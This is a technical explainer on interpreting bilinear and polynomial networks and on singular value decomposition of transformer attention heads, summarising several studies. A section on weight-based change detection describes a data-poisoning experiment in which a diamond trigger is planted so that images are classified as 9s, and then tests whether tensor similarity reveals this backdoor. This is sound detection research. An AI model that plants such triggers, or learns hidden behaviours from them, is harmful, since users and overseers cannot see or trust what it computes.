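Orthogonalisation works from the bottom layer up. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, the algorithm arranges the weights in a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. It factors this matrix into RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R is an h × h matrix that contains the scale and overlap of the original rows. Q becomes the new layer. The algorithm then multiplies R into the next layer twice, because that layer uses two copies of its input. At the end, all the layers are orthonormal, the unembedding contains the remaining scale and overlap, and the network computes exactly the same function as before.

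This step puts the hidden units on a common scale, so rescaling between layers doesn't affect the directions ODT finds at hidden connections, even though it can change the eigenvectors of a single layer.

Diagonalisation works from the top down. At each connection, the algorithm computes a Gram matrix G, which measures how strongly the rest of the network uses each direction. For a direction d of length 1, dᵀGd is the sum of the squared weights in the full array that pass through d. At the top, G = UᵀU, where U is the unembedding after absorbing R. To move down through a layer with weights f, the algorithm computes

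G_below[a, b] = Σ f[o, a, c] · G_above[o, o′] · f[o′, b, c],

summing over the outputs o and o′ and over the layer's other input c. Everything beneath c drops out of the formula because those layers are orthonormal. The eigenvectors of G are the singular vectors of the full array at that connection, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values.

Truncation keeps the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues at each connection and rewrites the layers on both sides in terms of them. This reduces the connection's width from h to r.

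The whole procedure takes time proportional to L·h⁴, so the time grows linearly with depth, but doubling the width multiplies it by 16. Memory is the tighter limit because the algorithm needs every layer's weights for all pairs of inputs, or about h³ numbers per layer. That is 17 million at a width of 256 and 69 billion at 4,096, a realistic width for a language model.

### What the error bound covers

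A network with L layers has 2^(L+1) − 1 connections when we count every copy, or 15 for three layers. If the deleted directions at each connection hold at most a fraction ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) of the total squared singular values, the full array changes by at most a fraction ε of its size. The fraction we can delete under this guarantee shrinks exponentially with depth, although the algorithm's running time doesn't grow exponentially. To guarantee a change of no more than 10%, we can delete 0.07% of the total at each connection in a three-layer network, but only about 0.0001% in a twelve-layer one.

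The bound limits how much the weights of the full array change, not the change in loss or accuracy. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, so only experiments can show how far a particular network can be truncated before its performance suffers too much.

### Low rank that single layers don't reveal

Decomposing layers separately can miss structure that appears when they are combined. For example, suppose a linear step on three inputs keeps inputs 1 and 2 and deletes input 3, and a second step keeps inputs 2 and 3 and deletes input 1. Each step has rank 2, but together they pass on only input 2, so their product has rank 1. An SVD of the first matrix treats inputs 1 and 2 as equally important because it doesn't take the second step into account. The Gram matrix at the connection reflects what the second step deletes, and its only nonzero eigenvalue belongs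 to input 2.

A similar effect appeared in a three-layer χ-net trained on greyscale SVHN images (photographs of house numbers). The network was 256 dimensions wide and classified about 85% of test images correctly. The effective dimension of each connection, a smooth count like effective rank, was computed using both ODT and an ordinary SVD of each layer alone.

| Connection | Each layer alone | ODT |
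|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Some of this large contrast has nothing to do with what the network learned. The last connection leads to only ten class scores, so at most ten directions there can matter, even in an untrained network. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* also calls the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix singular values, although they are the squares of singular values. If the ODT column uses them without taking square roots, the squaring makes its spectra look steeper than those from the ordinary SVD.

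The very low figures at the first two connections mostly reflect the constant input. Products with the constant account for about 90% of the norm of the first two layers' interaction matrices. These products are linear, so the two layers mostly add up patterns from the layer below. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 for every layer, still far below the SVD figures.

### How much of the network can be removed

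Accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how we count dimensions. Deleting about 70% of the χ-net's dimensions didn't lower its accuracy, and deleting about 90% lowered it only slightly. If the cuts were spread evenly, they would leave about 77 and 26 dimensions per connection. Both are well above 14, so some directions that add little to the effective dimension still help with classification.

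The loss dipped at around 90% truncation before rising sharply, and the researchers are unsure why it dipped. They suggest the network has a core that generalises well and a long tail of spurious correlations. In that case, deleting the whole tail would help, but deleting only part of it might upset a balance between its terms.

The truncated network was also easier to interpret. Rows of the embedding matrix, drawn as images in the new directions, showed edge detectors and rough digits. The interaction matrices of the first two layers were sparse, and the third was denser. Because the first two layers are almost linear, the researchers could trace the third layer's top eigenvector for each digit back to the pixels using only the products that involve the constant. The resulting pictures looked like typical digits. For 5, the negative eigenvectors showed a stroke closing the top of the digit,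 which would make it look like a 9.

This shortcut worked because the network barely uses its depth. A network with two nearly linear layers followed by a quadratic one is close to a single bilinear layer, and a one-layer χ-net reached 83.8%, compared with 85.4% for three layers. The quadratic step is essential, since a purely linear model reached only 23%. But we can't tell from this experiment how readable ODT's results would be for a network that computes something complicated in each layer.

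At depths from one to four layers, the χ-nets were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ReLU networks of the same depth. The gap was smallest at four layers, where the χ-net reached 86.5% and the ReLU network 88.0%.

### Comparing whole networks

Tensor similarity applies the same kind of recursion to a different problem, which is to measure how similar two networks are from their weights alone. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define it as the cosine similarity of the two networks' full arrays. The simplest case is a pair of bilinear neurons, one with weight vectors w and v and the other with w′ and v′. Up to a constant factor, the overlap of their symmetrised matrices is

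(w·w′)(v·v′) + (w·v′)(v·w′).

Suppose one neuron has w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and the other has these vectors swapped. Both compute x₁x₂. Comparing the weights position by position gives a similarity of 0, but the formula gives them the same overlap that either neuron has with itself, so their tensor similarity is 1.

For deeper networks, a matrix G carries the comparison upwards, starting as the identity matrix at the input. If a layer has matrices W, V and P in one network and W′, V′ and P′ in the other, the update is

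G_new = P [ (WGW′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGV′ᵀ) + (WGV′ᵀ) ⊙ (VGW′ᵀ) ] P′ᵀ.

The sum of the diagonal entries after the last layer is the overlap of the full arrays. Dividing this sum by the sizes of the two arrays gives a number between −1 and 1.

The researchers also derive a version that corresponds to comparing the networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs. For two quadratic outputs with interaction matrices Q and Q′, the average product of the outputs is

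2 · (sum of products of matching entries) + (trace of Q)(trace of Q′),

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. This lets us compute the average without sampling any inputs. Real inputs aren't Gaussian, so the researchers trained one-layer networks on nine kinds of artificial input and checked how well tensor similarity tracked the similarity of the networks' actual outputs. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for eight of them. It fell to 0.61 when one of the four inputs was always −10, because many of the weights then had no effect on the answer.

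A further problem with networks of several layers is that two of them can compute the same function and still have a low similarity. This happens because the recursion symmetrises each layer separately, as symmetrising the full array would destroy the tree structure that makes the calculation feasible. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the recursion gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers have nothing in common. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor.

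### Finding a change from the weights

The SVHN tests of tensor similarity used one-layer networks, where this problem doesn't arise. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, then added the remaining digits one at a time. They later removed the 9s from the training data, so that the network forgot them, and then put them back. Tensor similarity clearly separated the stages with 9s from those without. When the researchers compared only the part of the array that produces the score for 9, the network that had forgotten 9s resembled the networks that had not yet been trained on them. Comparing the weight matrices directly showed a much weaker pattern.

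In another experiment, they used training data in which 10% of the samples were images with a small black diamond in the corner, relabelled as 9s. The network learned to classify 96% of the images with the diamond as 9s, while its test accuracy on ordinary images remained at 81%. To measure how visible the change was, the researchers subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides of the change from the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side.

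| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gives the clearest signal, but requires knowing the trigger in advance. Tensor similarity doesn't require this, although its score of 0.24 is only moderately better than the 0.15 from a plain comparison of weight matrices. Further training changes a network's weights even without a hidden trigger, so these figures would be easier to judge alongside figures for the same amount of training on ordinary images.

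The language-model test used a transformer with two attention layers, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about four billion tokens of text. The researchers replaced softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, with the product of two linear attention patterns, so that the whole attention layer is a polynomial, as the method requires. They then compared 101 checkpoints from the training run.

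Tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's handling of common word sequences also kept changing through most of training, so the later phases may be real changes in what it had learned. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say in a post about the work that they didn't explore what the differences correspond to. The measure can detect a change and help locate it, but it doesn't explain what the network now computes.

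### How far whole-network analysis has got

ODT reduces the number of directions at each connection, but it doesn't necessarily make the links between them simple. In the discussion of that post, a researcher working on these networks explained that ODT leaves the layers densely connected, which makes it hard to describe later features in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the directions can help somewhat, but ODT is a form of SVD and requires them to be perpendicular, which may not give the fewest links.

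*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method for ordinary language models that drops this requirement. It trains a collection of rank-one pieces that add up almost exactly to the model's weights, while using as few as possible for any given input. There can be more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so they needn't be perpendicular. The researchers applied the method to all four layers of a 67-million-parameter model and used the result to edit how it predicts emoticons. Unlike ODT, the method needs text and a second trained network that estimates which pieces matter at each position.

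*TensorLens* (2026) describes how to write an entire ordinary transformer as a single tensor that changes with the input. This tensor can help explain what the model does on a particular text, but unlike a fixed weight tensor, it can't support conclusions about all inputs.

According to CompInterp, the χ-nets project page, work is under way to extend the methods to convolutional networks and transformers. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) describes training transformers built entirely from polynomial layers, with about 500 million parameters, at only a modest extra cost. Riggs guessed that four or five people were working full-time on interpreting such networks. Riggs expects that expanding these models into their individual polynomial terms would fail because the number of terms grows exponentially. As of 2026, Riggs had not been able to interpret a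 model of this kind the size of GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), and found even small language tasks and toy algorithms very hard to reverse-engineer.

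## Can networks with standard activation functions be analysed this way?

SwiGLU is widely used in modern language models, as *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes, but the exact decomposition doesn't work on it. The nonlinear function inside SwiGLU is Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 for very negative z to 1 for very positive z. A hidden neuron with weight vectors w and v therefore computes

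(w·x)(v·x) · sigmoid(v·x).

A SwiGLU neuron is a bilinear neuron multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. Because the gate depends on the input, no single interaction matrix describes the neuron. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes the Swish factor at its value for one input, which makes the layer exactly linear. But the resulting matrix is only valid for that input, so the analysis has to be repeated for each new one.

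To get a description that covers many inputs, researchers have trained bilinear models from the start, removed the gate from a trained model, and approximated ordinary MLPs with polynomials.

### Training bilinear models from the start

The argument that bilinear layers are practical goes back to *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), though Shazeer wasn't concerned with interpretability. Shazeer trained transformers to fill in missing stretches of web text and changed only the MLP layers. A GLU has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its hidden layer from 3,072 to 2,048 units to keep the parameter count and computation equal.

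Pearce and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on TinyStories, using a six-layer model with about 30 million parameters. The table shows the losses from both experiments (lower is better).

| MLP layer | Web text | TinyStories, equal data | TinyStories, equal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | – | – |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 1.337 | 1.337 |
| ReGLU (a GLU with ReLU) | 1.645 | 1.332 | 1.337 |
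| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 1.321 | 1.336 |

On web text, the bilinear layer achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. After fine-tuning on language-understanding tasks, neither the bilinear layer nor SwiGLU was consistently better. On the SQuAD reading test, the bilinear model answered slightly more questions exactly right (83.8% against 83.4%), but its average on the SuperGLUE benchmark was lower (73.8 against 74.6). Shazeer did not explain why GLUs work.

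On TinyStories, SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes through the data to reach the bilinear model's final loss. The gap almost disappeared when both models had the same training time. I trust the equal-data result more, because the equal-time result depends on the software. Swish adds very little arithmetic to the large matrix multiplications around it, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient implementation could change the equal-time result.

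Even a loss gap of about 1% can matter in a large model. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap between their losses grew with model size to 1% of the training loss, which the paper estimates could be equivalent to 20–25% of pre-training speed. Squared ReLU isn't a bilinear layer, so we can't infer from this how much worse the loss would be in a large bilinear model, but the result does mean we can't assume the 6% figure from TinyStories would hold at that scale.

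### Replacing attention as well

A bilinear MLP is enough for decomposing one layer, but analysing a whole transformer as a polynomial also requires replacing the softmax in its attention layers. In an ordinary head, position i has a query vector qᵢ, position j has a key vector kⱼ, and the head applies softmax to the scores qᵢ·kⱼ. Bilinear attention, as in the language model used to test tensor similarity, multiplies the scores from two sets of queries and keys:

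weight from i to j = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ).

These weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1. Each one is a product of four linear functions of the input. The head multiplies it by the vector being copied, which is also linear in the input, so the layer's output is a polynomial of degree five.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLPs with bilinear or softmax attention, and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The fully bilinear variant needed about 4% more data than the standard model, mostly because of its bilinear attention.

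Riggs's own estimate is wider, from 15% worse to 10% better than softmax attention, for several reasons:

- The bilinear-attention models had about 10% more parameters because of the extra queries and keys.
- Softmax attention ran much faster thanks to optimised GPU code, but Riggs counted every training step as taking the same time.
- In models the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial variants did much worse. Riggs suspects that the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size.
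- The models normalised their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so a small part of each model still falls outside the exact theory.

Bilinear attention could need less computation on long texts. The product of two dot products, (q·k)(q′·k′), is a dot product between two longer vectors. One lists every product of an entry of q with an entry of q′, and the other does the same for k and k′. With heads of width d, these vectors have d² entries. The head can therefore add up its keys and values once in a table of d³ numbers instead of comparing every pair of positions. This saves computation when the text is longer than d² tokens, or 16,384 tokens for a width of 128. However, the matrix of attention weights can have a rank of at most d², a limit that softmax doesn't have.

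These results make bilinear models a realistic choice for research, and perhaps for specialised systems where reliability matters more than training cost. They don't help with models that companies have already deployed. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and argue that polynomial models would still be useful as test beds even if they performed worse.

### Removing the gate from a trained model

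Pearce and colleagues also tried converting an existing model. Swish has a parameter β that controls how sharply the gate switches:

Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz).

Most SwiGLU models use β = 1. A large β makes the function behave like ReLU, and β = 1.7 is close to GELU, another common activation function. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. Lowering β to zero during training therefore removes the gate gradually.

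To see what this does to a neuron, we can rewrite the sigmoid using tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1:

½(w·x)(v·x) + ½(w·x)(v·x) · tanh(β(v·x)/2).

The first term is a bilinear neuron that doesn't depend on β, and the second disappears as β falls. The change in a neuron's output can be large. For v·x = −4, the gate rises from 0.02 to 0.5, so a neuron that was almost off now has a substantial output, while for v·x = 4 it falls from 0.98 to 0.5. The rest of the network needs time to adjust to these changes, so it makes sense to lower β gradually.

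The researchers tested this on the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, which had been pre-trained on three trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to zero over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. Because the text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, they also trained a baseline copy on the same amount of text without changing β. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the baseline's, and the gap was still shrinking. That difference makes its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 5% higher.

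This is a good result for one untuned schedule on a single GPU, using about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. But it doesn't show whether the converted model still computes its predictions the way the original did. Two models can predict equally well in different ways, just as the modular addition network's frequencies kept shifting after its accuracy was perfect.

Comparing each MLP's output before and after conversion would be a more direct check. The baseline model would need the same comparison, because further training on 400 million tokens changes any model somewhat. Pearce and colleagues report only the loss, so an eigenvector found in the converted model is not yet evidence about the original TinyLlama.

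Some layers are probably much easier to convert than others. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, replaced one MLP at a time with the linear function that best fitted its outputs. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6–2.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% for layer 10 but 513% for layer 0. A bilinear layer with biases can represent a linear function exactly, so it should be easy to replace the layers where the increase was small. Conversion is most likely to change the computation in the layers where the increase was large, and a low average loss could hide this.

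Balogh also replaced four of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs with fixed linear maps and fine-tuned the rest, which lowered perplexity by 10.2%. The paper presents this as an improvement, but fine-tuning without replacing any MLPs lowered perplexity by 14.8%. Fine-tuning therefore more than made up for the loss of four nonlinear layers, but the model performed better with them in place.

### Fitting a polynomial to an ordinary MLP

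Belrose and Rigg leave the trained network unchanged and find the quadratic function that approximates it with the smallest average squared error. This function depends on which inputs the average covers. They use Gaussian inputs with a chosen mean and covariance, which avoids fitting other quirks of a dataset and lets them calculate the function's coefficients directly from the network's weights.

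For an MLP with ReLU, the formulas have a simple interpretation. The best linear approximation replaces each neuron with a straight line whose slope is the probability that the neuron is active. In the best quadratic approximation, the interaction matrix for an output direction is

Q = ½(c₁h₁w₁w₁ᵀ + c₂h₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …),

where w is a neuron's input weights, c is its weight on the output direction, and h is the probability density of its input at zero, where ReLU bends. A neuron whose input is rarely near zero is almost linear, so it adds almost nothing to Q. The matrix is already symmetric, and we can find its eigenvectors as before.

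For a single neuron whose input z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the best quadratic is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z².

This approximation is off by 0.20 at z = 0, almost exact at z = ±2, and off by about 1.4 at z = ±4. It explains about 97% of the variance in the neuron's output, compared with 73% for the best straight line.

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on an MLP with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, with means and covariances matching those of the ten digits. People find it hard to tell these samples from real MNIST images.

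The single-neuron calculation gives about 97% for a wide ReLU network with random weights and no biases, so the 95% figure isn't evidence that training made the network close to quadratic. But it does mean the approximation is accurate enough to be worth interpreting.

The top eigenvector for the digit 3 looked like noise early in training and later became a recognisable 3. It was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, then developed artefacts as the network overfitted. The linear coefficients for the same digit became recognisable earlier, which agrees with the error measurements. Between roughly 500 and 4,000 steps, the linear approximation became much worse while the quadratic one stayed about as good, which suggests that the network was learning patterns that depend on pairs of pixels.

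To check whether the approximation captures what the network relies on, Belrose and Rigg removed directions from the test images. The original network's accuracy fell below 50% when they removed four directions and close to chance when they removed ten, although people could still read the digits. This is strong evidence for the linear approximation only, because the directions came from an SVD of the linear coefficients. They didn't run the same test on the quadratic eigenvectors.

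### Why language models are harder

The formulas quickly become impractical as inputs grow. An image of 784 pixels has 307,720 different pairs of pixels, counting each pixel paired with itself, and the general solution needs a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg therefore calculated the quadratic coefficients for standard Gaussian inputs, where that matrix is diagonal, and then adjusted them by training on samples from the mixture. They consider degree two the highest that is feasible to calculate this way for large models.

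SwiGLU has a shortcut. Since Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, a SwiGLU layer without biases satisfies

SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

The right-hand side is the bilinear layer with the same weights. If inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the second-degree part of the best quadratic approximation is exactly half of that bilinear layer. We can therefore compute that part's interaction matrices from a deployed model's weights without fitting anything.

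However, the approximation is worse than for ReLU. If w·x and v·x are independent standard Gaussians, the best quadratic explains only about 82% of a SwiGLU neuron's variance. Real activations also aren't symmetric around zero, so the shortcut would only be approximate.

The available evidence from a real language model is discouraging. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh subtracted the best linear approximation from MLP outputs in GPT-2 small and fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the remainder. On the 10% of tokens where this remainder was largest, the polynomials explained at most 6% of its variance in layer 9 and 26% in layer 11. For comparison, a quadratic explains about 88% of what a straight line leaves unexplained in the single ReLU neuron above. Balogh concludes that these layers work more like switches that send some tokens through a very different computation.

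This test was demanding, which makes its result hard to compare with the 95% on MNIST. It left out the linear part and all the easier tokens. It also reduced each input from 768 dimensions to the 50 along which inputs vary most, though a neuron may depend on the dimensions that were dropped. A more direct test of whether the approximation is usable would be to fit a quadratic to the full input, replace the MLP with it, and measure the model's loss.

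### Exactness or the original model

| Approach | Is the decomposition exact? | Does it describe the original model? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a bilinear model | Yes | No, it requires a new model |
| Remove the gate | Yes, for the converted model | Unknown |
| Fit a polynomial | No | Yes, with an error that depends on the inputs |
| Freeze the gate | Yes, for one input | Yes, for that input |

Training a bilinear model is the best option for studying how networks learn, since it doesn't have to match an existing model. For checking a deployed model, the polynomial approximation is more relevant because its coefficients come from that model's own weights. But even a fit that explains 95% of the variance can be badly wrong on rare inputs, including those that trigger a hidden behaviour. If the fit is poor, as it may be in GPT-2's later layers, the approximation provides neither an exact decomposition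 nor a reliable description of the original model. Applying SVD directly to a standard model's weight matrices avoids this approximation but covers only the linear steps.

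## What does singular value decomposition reveal in standard transformers?

Attention heads are the easiest part of a standard transformer to decompose. Apart from softmax, a head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices, so researchers can apply SVD to the heads of GPT-2 or CLIP without first removing a gate or fitting a polynomial.

### The QK and OV matrices

Let xᵢ be the residual stream vector at position i. Its query is W_Q xᵢ and the key at position j is W_K xⱼ, so up to a constant factor the head's attention score is

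score from i to j = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ.

The matrix in brackets is the QK matrix. After softmax, the head multiplies W_O W_V xⱼ by the attention weight and adds the result to position i. The product W_O W_V is the OV matrix.

The SVD of the QK matrix gives pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side. Unlike a bilinear layer's matrix, the QK matrix can't be made symmetric without changing the attention scores, because the vectors on its two sides come from different positions.

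A head's width limits the rank of both matrices, even before training. In GPT-2 small the limit is 64, because the queries, keys and W_V x each contain 64 numbers.

If we fill the two factors of such a matrix with independent random numbers, their product has an effective rank of about 61. A random 768 × 768 matrix without the bottleneck has an effective rank of about 550, so any head looks very low-rank by comparison. Only an effective rank well below 61 would suggest that training had concentrated the head's spectrum.

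### Eigenvalues and copying

Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of OV matrices to find heads that copy tokens. They first multiplied by the embedding matrix E and the unembedding matrix U:

C = U W_O W_V E.

C has one row and one column per token. The entry in row i and column j is how much full attention to token j adds to token i's score as the next token. The diagonal entries therefore measure how much each token raises its own score.

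An eigenvector of C is a weighted group of tokens. Attending to that mixture raises the scores of the same tokens, in the same proportions, if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers them if it is negative. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues raises the attended token's score on average. Elhage and colleagues summarise this by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 when all of them are positive.

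GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so C would have about 2.5 billion entries. We can find its non-zero eigenvalues without building it, because they are the same as those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V E U W_O.

Singular values can't replace eigenvalues here. A head that copies every token and a head that suppresses every token equally strongly have identical singular values, since these are never negative. But eigenvalues can also mislead, because C isn't symmetric. For example,

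```
(  4   3 )
( -2  -1 )
```

has eigenvalues 2 and 1, yet the second token lowers its own score by 1.

### Reading singular vectors as lists of words

Singular vectors can show which words an attention head deals with. We can interpret an output direction of the OV matrix by taking its dot product with every token's unembedding vector and listing the tokens with the highest values. Millidge and Black (2022) did this in *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable* and found lists of related words. In some heads, most singular vectors were about the same topic.

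Reversing both directions of a pair leaves the term unchanged, so each pair has two word lists. The head promotes one list when the input's projection is positive and the other when it is negative.

In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) extended the method to input directions and tried it on three of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. In the last layer, nine of the twelve heads were readable. One dealt with jobs and industries, pairing "Dairy" with "USDA" and "trading" with "Sales", while others dealt with place names, people's names or gendered words. Only one head was readable in layer 5, with terms from politics and chemistry, and none were readable in layer 0.

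Tokens are less suited to describing heads far from the unembedding, as with middle MLPs. This may explain the poor result for layer 5, but not the one for layer 0, whose inputs are still close to the raw token embeddings.

Molina also multiplied the embeddings of common nouns by the QK matrices directly, which gave readable results in layer 0. Some heads matched a word with itself. Another matched words with words or word pieces that can come just before them, such as "time" with "space" and "lunch", and "world" with "under" and "Nether". So these heads do something recognisable with words that isn't visible in their singular vectors. This may be because a head that treats all words alike has nearly equal singular values, which makes its singular vectors almost arbitrary, like eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues.

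Molina judged readability by looking at the lists and reports no comparison with random directions. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so even the tokens closest to a random direction may look related. For each pair, Molina also chose the sign that brought the output direction closest to some token, which makes readable lists more likely.

### What the word lists leave out

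GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before each head and before the unembedding. This step subtracts the vector's mean, rescales the vector to a fixed length, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned bias. Researchers can absorb the learned factors into the weight matrices, but doing so changes the singular vectors. They can't absorb the rescaling, because it depends on everything else in the residual stream. The same output direction can therefore change token scores a lot on one input and only a little on another.

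The length of the token vectors also affects the lists. Molina found that GPT-2's longest token vectors belong to odd strings such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and its shortest to common words such as "at" and "in", so ranking tokens by dot product favours the odd strings. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) subtract the average token vector and scale every token vector to the same length. They found that this reduces the weight of tokens that are hard to interpret.

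The word lists include only a head's direct effect on the scores, so they also miss how MLP layers can amplify or cancel what the head writes.

The lists' largest gap is that they don't show which inputs activate a direction. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) gives a clear example from GPT-2 small. The strongest output direction of one head in the last layer points towards "herself", "her" and "hers", and its singular value of 22.07 is more than twice that of any other gender direction the paper lists. The input's average projection onto this direction was 0.755 when the right pronoun was "he" and 0.774 when it was "she", so it pushes towards feminine words about equally in both cases, even though its list and singular value make it look like the mechanism for choosing "she". A weaker direction in another head, with a singular value of 9.15, did distinguish the two cases,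 with averages of −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she".

### Singular directions inside known circuits

Ahmad and colleagues wanted to know how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for tasks whose main attention heads earlier researchers had identified. They gave every direction in the attention and MLP matrices a mask value between 0 and 1, then trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the originals.

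In the indirect-object task, the model reads that Mary and John were together and that John gave someone a drink, and it has to name Mary as the person who received it. In the year task, the model completes a phrase such as "from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it completes a tag question about a named person with "he" or "she".

| Task | Directions kept | Exact match | Accuracy, masked / full model |
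|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 77% | 70% / 79% |
| Year | 4.8% | 33% | – |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% / 77% |

Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which the masked and full models give the same answer. Ahmad and colleagues describe the loss of performance as minimal, which is fair for the pronoun task but not for the year task. An exact match of 33% on the year task means that the masked model usually predicted a different year from the full model, though its answers may still be correct because each prompt has many correct years.

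The table gives the share of non-zero directions that were kept. Ahmad and colleagues also report a "full" sparsity of 98.7% to 99.5%, which counts directions that were zero from the start. Those figures are higher partly because the heads are narrow, so the share of non-zero directions is a fairer measure.

The masked model also had more information than the table shows, because masked directions in the OV and MLP matrices still carried activations from a corrupted prompt (a similar prompt with a different answer). The experiment therefore shows that a few directions carry most of the difference between two similar prompts, but not that GPT-2 could do the task with only 9% of its directions.

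Ahmad and colleagues then examined a head in layer 9 that earlier work had called a "name mover" because it copies names to the output. They found that directions within the head behave differently in ways this single label doesn't describe. One direction of its QK matrix gave names an average score of +3.52 and verbs such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44. Another highlighted names, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third picked out the first token of the text, whatever it was.

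However, a plausible description of a direction doesn't prove that the task depends on it. In a head that matters for the year task, one direction gave its highest score to the relevant year in 91% of prompts, yet its mask value was almost zero. Other directions in the same head also picked out the year, so this one was probably redundant.

To test for a causal effect, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activations of the gender-associated OV directions with the average for the opposite pronoun. They also tried scaling the change.

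| Strength of the change | "he" answers flipped to "she" | "she" answers flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers report that the intervention flips predictions with perfect accuracy, but it does so in both directions only when the change is amplified. They chose output directions that point towards particular pronouns and added the change to the final residual stream, so a large enough change was bound to flip the answer. The results without amplification are more informative. The effect is strong on "he" prompts and weak on "she" prompts.

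Ahmad and colleagues also say that their selected directions preserve the model's predictions much better than random directions or those with the largest singular values, but their tables contain no figures for this comparison.

### Do singular vectors line up with features?

These studies assume that a head's singular vectors correspond to features the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this assumption in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model with known features. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one attention head. The head was trained to attend when one particular feature was present at the query position and another at the key position. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors in the QK matrix pointed along those two features.

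The same happened with 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions. The features that mattered to the head also became nearly perpendicular to the others, as they must for several of them to match singular vectors. Because the researchers built the model so that attention depended on specific pairs of linear features, the result shows that alignment can arise, but not how common it is in language models.

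The features in a real model are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested alignment indirectly. If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few singular pairs should account for the attention score. They used the Pythia-160M heads that earlier researchers had linked to the indirect-object task. For each attended token, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from its score and split the difference into one contribution per singular pair. They measured how concentrated these contributions were using a formula that equals the effective rank divided by the number of terms.

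The contributions became more concentrated during training. This trend disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors and kept the singular values unchanged, so the spectrum alone can't explain the concentration. This is the best comparison with random directions in any of these language-model studies. Some heads showed much less concentration than others, perhaps because more features affect them.

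Franco and colleagues also report that one to four singular pairs were typically enough to reconstruct the attention difference. This count probably understates how many pairs matter, because it stops once the chosen terms add up to at least the total. If the contributions were 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total would be 2, so the count would stop after the first term even though the other three clearly matter.

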